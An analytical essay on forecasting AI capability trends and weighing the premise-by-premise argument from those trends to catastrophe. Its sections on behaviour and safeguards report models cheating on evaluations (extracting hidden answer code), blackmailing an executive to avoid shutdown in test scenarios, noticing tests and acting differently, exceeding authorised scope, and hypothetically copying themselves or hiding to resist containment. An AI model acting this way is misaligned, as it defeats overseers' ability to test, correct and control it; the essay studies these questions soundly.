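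These differences compound. Suppose that the best models today have a 50% time horizon of one working week. Each doubling time then gives a different forecast:

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019, as of 2025 | 3 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10 weeks | 102 weeks |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 17 weeks | 295 weeks |

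After two years, the highest forecast is about 27 times the lowest. A long window includes more models, but some come from years when developers trained them quite differently. A short window reflects current methods better, but a few unusual models can change the forecast.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the rate hasn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos, but he thinks this argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

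The shape of the curve is another choice. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It doesn't use a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Growth hasn't slowed yet, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data so far are therefore a poor guide to whether there is a ceiling, or where.

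Errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, even if only a few people tried it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

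An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would move a forecast date by a little over four months. Assigning stronger people to the harder tasks could also change the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done this.

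### When models outrun the tasks

A test can't measure how capable a model is if the model passes nearly all of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it, and it had too few that were long enough.

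Newsroom America reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks expected to take people far longer. Those times may be estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive. METR already uses experts' guesses for some tasks where it has no reliable human times. If it has to do this more often as tasks get longer, measurements at the top of the chart will be less reliable than those at the bottom.

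Models also cheat on some test tasks, which makes their capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR said the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting such a run as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure, and neither choice shows whether the model could have done the task without cheating.

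### A particular ability

Researchers disagree about whether abilities such as GPT-3's addition really appear suddenly. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The usual test of addition gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of q of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which looks much more like steady improvement. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, they found gradual gains with size.

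Their explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at some tasks until their training error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that changes smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Gradual underlying progress helps forecasters only if they know in advance what to measure.

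Later work suggests that predicting a particular ability from smaller models is possible but unreliable. In a 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter how performance scaled.

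Extrapolating a popular benchmark over a year can work better. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time. The forecast was somewhat too high but would have been a good guide for planning a year ahead.

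Knowing how developers train models also helps to predict which abilities will improve quickly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Results on METR's new tasks fit this pattern, with models doing worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. But we can't use this pattern to predict when models will catch up, because a new training method could change it.

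### Behaviour in use

Predicting what a model will do once people start using it is even harder. Ganguli and colleagues emphasise that people can type anything into a language model, so its developers may not know about an ability until somebody asks for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic they liked.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described an early example. Capability was rising very fast in some sense, but the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

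Some of the gap exists because test tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how the company's coding agents did on its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

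Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons he extrapolates from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He acknowledges that METR expected some difference, perhaps as much as tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than METR's newcomers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

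Naam's figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's report that agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, but the two are compatible if β is small. A small β would mean that, on real work, agents fail at a fair number of short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones. The 80% horizon would then be very short even though the 50% horizon is measured in hours. OpenAI also found that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which suggests that rapid improvement on tests carries over to real work. The gap between tests and real work is therefore more a reason to be careful about estimates of how capable agents are than to doubt that they have improved.

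Models' behaviour also contributes to the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues say that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test won't correct the result, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

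### Trends and laws

Even a well-measured trend may not continue. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished trends from laws in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which criticised theories claiming to predict the course of history. A law holds whenever and wherever its conditions are met, while a trend, such as the growth of a population, is a fact about a particular period and depends on conditions that can change. A trend that has lasted for centuries may therefore reverse within a decade. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be explained, but he objected that historicists treated them as laws and so made unconditional predictions. He thought they were entitled to predict only that a trend would continue while its conditions lasted.

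The rise of the time horizon over the years is a trend in this sense. A scaling law is closer to what Popper meant by a law, because it predicts the error of a given kind of model if somebody uses a certain amount of computing power on it, though it doesn't predict whether anybody will.

The trend therefore depends partly on the supply of computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The chips also do more useful work than before. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

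If quarterly additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would be almost 100 times as large after five years, and investors could afford them only if falling prices offset most of the increase. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, but consider it possible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030.

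Algorithms may be the least predictable of the conditions. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers can expand a method very quickly while its share is small by moving resources from elsewhere, but once its share is large, it can grow only about as fast as their total resources. This is the kind of prediction Popper wanted, because it names the condition that will fail. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

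Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. His argument rules out describing next year's best training method today, but not estimating how fast methods will improve on average. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

AI itself may now be one of the conditions, since it helps to develop its successors. Naam reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it. If spending caused the speed-up, progress should slow when spending does, but a speed-up caused by AI could sustain itself for longer. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. METR's *Independent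 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Extrapolation in other technologies

Other technologies show how long such conditions tend to last. In a 2013 paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, using the early part of each record to predict the later part. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. So extrapolating a steady rate often works, but the errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

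Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast the errors should grow in *How predictable is technological progress?*, published in 2016, and checked their answer against 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and a forecaster estimates the constant from m past yearly changes, then her average squared error when she forecasts τ years ahead is

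K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which recurs in every year of the forecast.

Suppose K is 0.15 and a forecaster has five years of data. Her typical error is about 18% for next year and a factor of 2.3 in either direction for ten years ahead, so a predicted cost of $100 could easily be $44 or $230. With twenty years of data, the factor for ten years ahead falls to 1.8. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors followed this pattern fairly well once they accounted for correlation between shocks in successive years, which makes the errors larger. Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve less steadily.

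These results may not hold for AI capability. The studies measured costs rather than what a technology could do, and Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved, so we can learn little from their data about those that stalled early. The formula still shows how a short record affects a forecast. When the forecast horizon τ is longer than the record m, misjudging the rate of improvement adds more error than all future shocks combined. In a forecast fitted only to AI models released since 2024, this happens about three years ahead.

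## The argument from the trend to catastrophe, premise by premise

Suppose the capability trend lets a forecaster say that highly capable AI is probably coming. Before she can say that a catastrophe is probably coming too, she needs to know what such AI could do, what it or its users would do, and whether anybody could stop them. A strong version of the argument has five premises:

1. The trend continues until AI systems outperform people at most work.
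2. Such systems could cause a catastrophe.
3. Some system, or somebody using one, would act in a way that causes it.
4. The safeguards against this fail.
5. Nobody contains the damage before it becomes catastrophic.

If all five premises are true, a catastrophe happens, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to doubt at least one of them. To estimate the probability that all five are true, one can estimate how likely each premise is, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates. A capability trend is direct evidence only for the first premise.

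### Carlsmith's six estimates

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument for one kind of catastrophe premise by premise. In this catastrophe, AI systems seek power their developers never meant them to have, until people permanently lose control of their future. His argument doesn't cover a person who uses an obedient AI system to start a pandemic.

Carlsmith describes "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. His estimates are for the years up to 2070, and each is conditional on the claims above it in the table being true.

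| Claim | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
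| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The capability trend bears mainly on the 65% in the first row. If someone became certain that APS systems will be possible and affordable, and changed nothing else, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Certainty about the first row can't account for that increase, so he must have become more worried about a later step or about routes to catastrophe that the six claims leave out.

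He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the claims, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### The trend continues far enough

The best objection to the first premise is that "most work" covers far more than the tasks on which anyone has measured a trend. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that some work leaves little room to do better than people. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic. People also improve when they get better tools. An AI artist far faster than any human artist of 2015 might have been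 barely faster than a person using an image generator in late 2022.

But the argument for catastrophe doesn't require AI to excel at "most work," let alone everything. Carlsmith's systems only have to excel at some tasks that bring power, and a system that can't repair a boiler could still be very good at breaking into computers.

Carlsmith was also unsure whether useful AI would consist of agents that plan. He gave a 20% chance that the incentives to build such agents would be weak, because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs just as well. This looks less likely than it did in 2021, now that OpenAI gives its coding agents research tasks that would take a person hours. But these agents may still lack the strategic awareness that Carlsmith requires.

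### Such systems could cause a catastrophe

Evidence that AI systems are getting better at a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, supports this premise directly. Evidence of general improvement supports it only if intelligence brings enough power, and Grace thinks people overestimate how much it brings. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, to Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. His advantage comes almost entirely from what other people have discovered, built and organised.

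Grace argues that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. In the Manhattan Project, a hundred thousand people needed several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She also points out that elephants don't rule gnats despite being more intelligent, and she doubts that intelligence outweighs money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy, which AI systems may lack.

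The best reply is that developers can run many copies of a model at once, and the copies needn't be much cleverer than people to do more work together than a large research institute. Grace agrees that quantity matters. She thinks AI systems that were collectively slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. Her objection is therefore strongest against the claim that one system slightly above human level could suddenly take over. It is much weaker against the risk of a user releasing a pathogen with AI's help, since that takes far less power than ruling the world.

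The need for physical experiments may be another limit. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) accepts that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every mental task, could greatly speed up research. But he doubts that it could easily invent something like self-replicating microscopic factories, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. If he is right, the most extreme catastrophes require the trend to continue well past human level.

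### Some system or user would act to cause it

A capability trend is weak evidence for this premise, because the premise depends on how AI systems tend to behave and what their users intend, including how many users want to cause mass death.

If the danger is the AI system itself, the usual argument starts from its goals. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system that single-mindedly pursues a goal has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. Developers train a model on examples and scores rather than writing goals into it directly, and a model whose goals only roughly match theirs might behave as well in training as one whose goals match exactly.

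Grace replies that systems can be goal-directed to very different degrees. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot reliably tidies the house, but none of its rules would make it look for strange new ways to do so. Likewise, an AI system might try to make Walmart profitable the way a person would, with forecasts and strategic plans, and never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

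Even for a system with real goals, conquest may not be worth the effort. Grace uses her own wish for good romance as an example. She thinks taking over the universe would help if she could do it without effort, but it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". Taking over is probably easier for an AI system, though how much easier is an empirical question. Many goals are also short-term. A system that cares only about winning its current timed chess game shouldn't spend the game accumulating resources.

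Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, had argued that human values are fragile, and that a system with all of them except boredom might create a future in which one pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

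Defenders of the argument reply that producing a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image, which can look grotesque. A system that searches hard for whatever scores best may find cases where its values and ours differ, even if they agree throughout its training. A system can also fully understand human values without sharing them. I find neither side's analogy decisive, because the outcome depends on how hard future systems will search and what they will search for.

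### Does undesired behaviour grow with capability?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show both increases and decreases in undesired behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these figures don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

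Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such cases are poor evidence that AI systems have alien motives, because blackmail is a familiar human behaviour. They add that AI blackmail is rare outside tests, and that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 while also becoming far more capable. They published the essay through their AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

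Training can reduce some undesired behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

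Cheating has been more persistent. In June 2025, METR found that o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. A year later, METR found its highest cheating rate yet in GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

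These results come from different tests, so they can't go on one graph. They still count against both the simple view that more capable models automatically behave worse and the simple view that they automatically behave better. Developers change their training methods from one model to the next, and reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the scorer doesn't detect.

Harm could also rise while the rate of misbehaviour falls. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and does a million tasks a day, it misbehaves 1,000 times a day. If its more capable successor misbehaves in one task in 10,000 but does 100 million tasks a day, it misbehaves 10,000 times a day and can do more damage each time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) similarly describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk.

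### The safeguards fail

Better AI can strengthen safeguards as well as test them. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could watch a more capable system for signs of malice by reading its memory, outputs and emails. AI systems might also help researchers solve alignment. Barnett and his co-authors expect the ordinary engineering process to work for AI. Engineers release a version, find its faults and fix them in the next, which is how cars and planes became much safer.

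Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this process stops working once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Until then, developers can learn from their failures, but afterwards a single failure is fatal. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

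Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp line between AI that people can switch off like a tool and AI that could take over the world. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off that way, yet it couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle range, where people can still notice problems and correct them. Kraus also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't explained why they expect a sharp line.

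A middle range helps only if developers have time to learn from it. Suppose a company needs six months to find and fix a new kind of misbehaviour. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its newest models will by then have horizons about three times as long as those of the models it studied, and the fix may not work on them. Some problems may also stay hidden. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals could behave well for years after release because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of detection.

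### Nobody contains the damage

AI could do enormous harm without causing a catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes. His threshold for serious damage, $1 trillion, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Even if AI did that much damage, he thought humanity would more likely than not keep control.

His main reason is that people react to disasters. They recall products, pass laws and sometimes give up a technology, as when nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors. Many other AI systems may also exist by then, and some could help stop the dangerous ones.

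The reply is that an AI system could resist containment. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith says, it isn't trying to spread. An AI system with the goal of surviving might copy itself, hide or turn people against each other. Past accidents are therefore a poor guide to containment, but only for systems that have such goals. Containing a pathogen that a person releases depends more on how it spreads and whether there is a vaccine.

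A fast trend makes containment harder if the dangerous system is ahead of the systems defending against it, though the defending systems could just as well be ahead. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, a system with a six-month lead had a horizon 1.8 times as long as its rival's. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same lead means a horizon 3.2 times as long.

### Would the argument also condemn corporations?

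Grace's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual, and nobody knows how to give them exactly human values. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take the future away from humanity. They do cause real problems, but people mostly keep those under control.

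One could reply that corporations consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the argument then has to include the difference. For example, its premise could be that the danger comes from goal-directed systems that think much faster than people and don't depend on them. A capability trend supports the claim about speed but is much weaker evidence of independence, because AI systems that rely on people for chips, electricity and legal permission are in some ways in the same position as a company.

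### When the premises move together

So far, we have treated Carlsmith's first claim as certain without changing his other five estimates, but evidence about the trend could change those too. He describes fifty years as a long time to make progress on alignment. Someone who learns that APS systems will arrive in five years should probably raise her estimate that safe systems will be much harder to build, because most of that time is gone. He also says that a rapid rise in capability would leave less time to learn from failures.

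Suppose she is certain of the first claim, that dangerous AI is possible, and raises both of Carlsmith's 40% estimates, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for the loss of human control, to 50%. The total becomes 12.4%. If a regular trend instead helps people prepare, as in the earlier example, and she lowers both estimates from 40% to 30%, the total is 4.4%. That is less than Carlsmith's original 5.1%, even though she is still certain of the first claim.

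### Multiplying many steps

Some critics think Carlsmith's method makes the answer too low regardless of the evidence. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, which put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. Trump won it. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance of clearing the sixth should be well above 50%.

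The same could happen with AI. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and the safeguards weak. Carlsmith's 40% for the next step is meant to take that into account, but he admits that it is hard to imagine having learned all of it. Small errors like this compound. Raising each of the four middle estimates by ten percentage points would raise the total from 5.1% to 10.4%.

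He lists two further problems. People may hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim lowers the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims is false, for example if someone builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. If his individual estimates are right, his total is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

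His defence is that fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This is close to his original estimate, but that is only mildly reassuring, since he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the original six claims. A long list can also make catastrophe look too likely. If survival requires four things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 41%. The remedy in both cases is to ask what would already have happened before each step, and whether the same outcome could be reached without it.

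### Ice cubes, lottery tickets and AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think there are many ways around. They distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls" in a passage that Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anybody can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider both artificial minds exceeding human ones and human extinction from superintelligence to be easy calls.

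In a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that an easy call is a prediction about where a system will settle, whatever path it takes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. They tell a detailed story of one takeover, but in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, they warn that any particular story soon becomes very unlikely. They write that the outcome can still be predictable because many paths lead to the same destination.

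That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely because each story about it is unlikely. It works less well when all the paths share a step. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has twenty independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 88%. But if the chance of building a hostile superintelligence is only 20%, the chance of catastrophe by these routes is about 18%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 20%. Having many methods of attack is evidence that an AI could win, but not that it would want to fight. Quirk takes roughly this position, agreeing that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but less persuaded that it would certainly decide to.

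The two analogies work because a theory connects the start to the end, so we can predict the outcome and work out when that prediction would be wrong. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible draws, and we can count how many of them make a given ticket win the jackpot. For the ice cube, we can compare the heat needed with the heat available. Melting 20 grams of ice at 0°C takes about 6.7 kilojoules. Cooling 200 grams of water from 80°C to freezing point releases about 67 kilojoules, enough to melt all the ice. Cooling only 15 grams releases about 5 kilojoules, so some of the ice will remain until heat comes in from the room.

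For AI, the theory would have to connect a system's training to the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it produced people who love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the goal of reproduction. They expect training to produce goals that are just as hard to predict and very unlikely to match ours.

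Barnett and his co-authors think this comparison fails. Evolution can change behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is more like human learning. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. But this is also an analogy, and unlike a neural network, the child starts with a human brain.

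They also object that the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of being a poisoner.

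The cookie example is less damaging than it looks, because we know from other sources that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable record for superintelligent systems, but that also undermines the claim that extinction is an easy call. If good behaviour in today's models can't show that later ones will be safe, then confidence that later ones will be deadly has to come from a theory of training that researchers have tested in some other way. We can use the heat calculation to work out how little water would leave the ice unmelted, but we can't use an analogy with evolution to work out which kinds of training would produce safe goals, so the analogy is not yet such a theory.

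## Whether defences and institutions respond in time

The damage a capable AI system does depends partly on what people have done to prepare for it. If a model learns in June to exploit a flaw in hospital software, it can't use that flaw against hospitals that fixed it in May. Forecasting harm therefore requires predicting how people will respond as well as what AI will be able to do, and a capability trend is mainly evidence about what AI will be able to do.

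### Capability and response lack a common scale

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the race as a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They use C_AI for the consequential things that AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for society's capacity to understand, monitor and restrain those systems. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate G. They also say that a widening gap wouldn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have spare margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

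AI capability and defences have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other can't measure the gap between them. METR measures AI capability in hours of human work, while defences consist of software patches, vaccines, inspectors and laws. Comparing growth rates doesn't solve the problem. If METR's measure doubles while the number of inspectors rises by half, the inspectors may be falling behind, or the job may have needed only a few more of them.

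For a single hazard, attack and defence can sometimes be compared by how long each takes. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, and defenders need 30 days to install the fix, so the defenders finish first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days and the defenders' to 15, both sides are faster, but the attackers now finish first. Forecasting this would require data on how fast defenders install fixes, which no capability benchmark measures.

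### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument that society will have time to respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

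In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that rising capability leads to a loss of control only if AI systems also gain power. They think people can prevent AI systems from gaining power with methods already used in other fields, such as giving each program only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit.

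"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses.

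Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. A model used to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but spam filters and staff training still help protect recipients. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, people would stop using it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this analysis. They also admit that regulators were slow to act on social media, whose harms are much harder to trace to a product than those of a car crash.

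### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems soon automate AI research and become superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, objected in a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine the pace. A hospital may deliberate for years over a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this mostly bypassed their institutions. The scenario also depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies in particular face few obstacles to using their own models.

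Narayanan and Kapoor argued that real-world learning has speed limits, since self-driving cars needed two decades of careful road testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data present systems need, which could change. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections, for example. The project sees no reason why AI's abilities should stop at the human level. It concedes that forecasting might be near its limit, but points out that people have found ways to improve it several times since the 1980s.

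The reply accepts that monitoring and access limits work as controls on AI near human level. It compares using them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on an encrypted web connection for protection from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies facing an enemy like that also check the loyalty of their own agents, which for AI would mean solving alignment. The analogy explains why ordinary security might fail against such a system, but it assumes the system is hostile, which is a separate premise.

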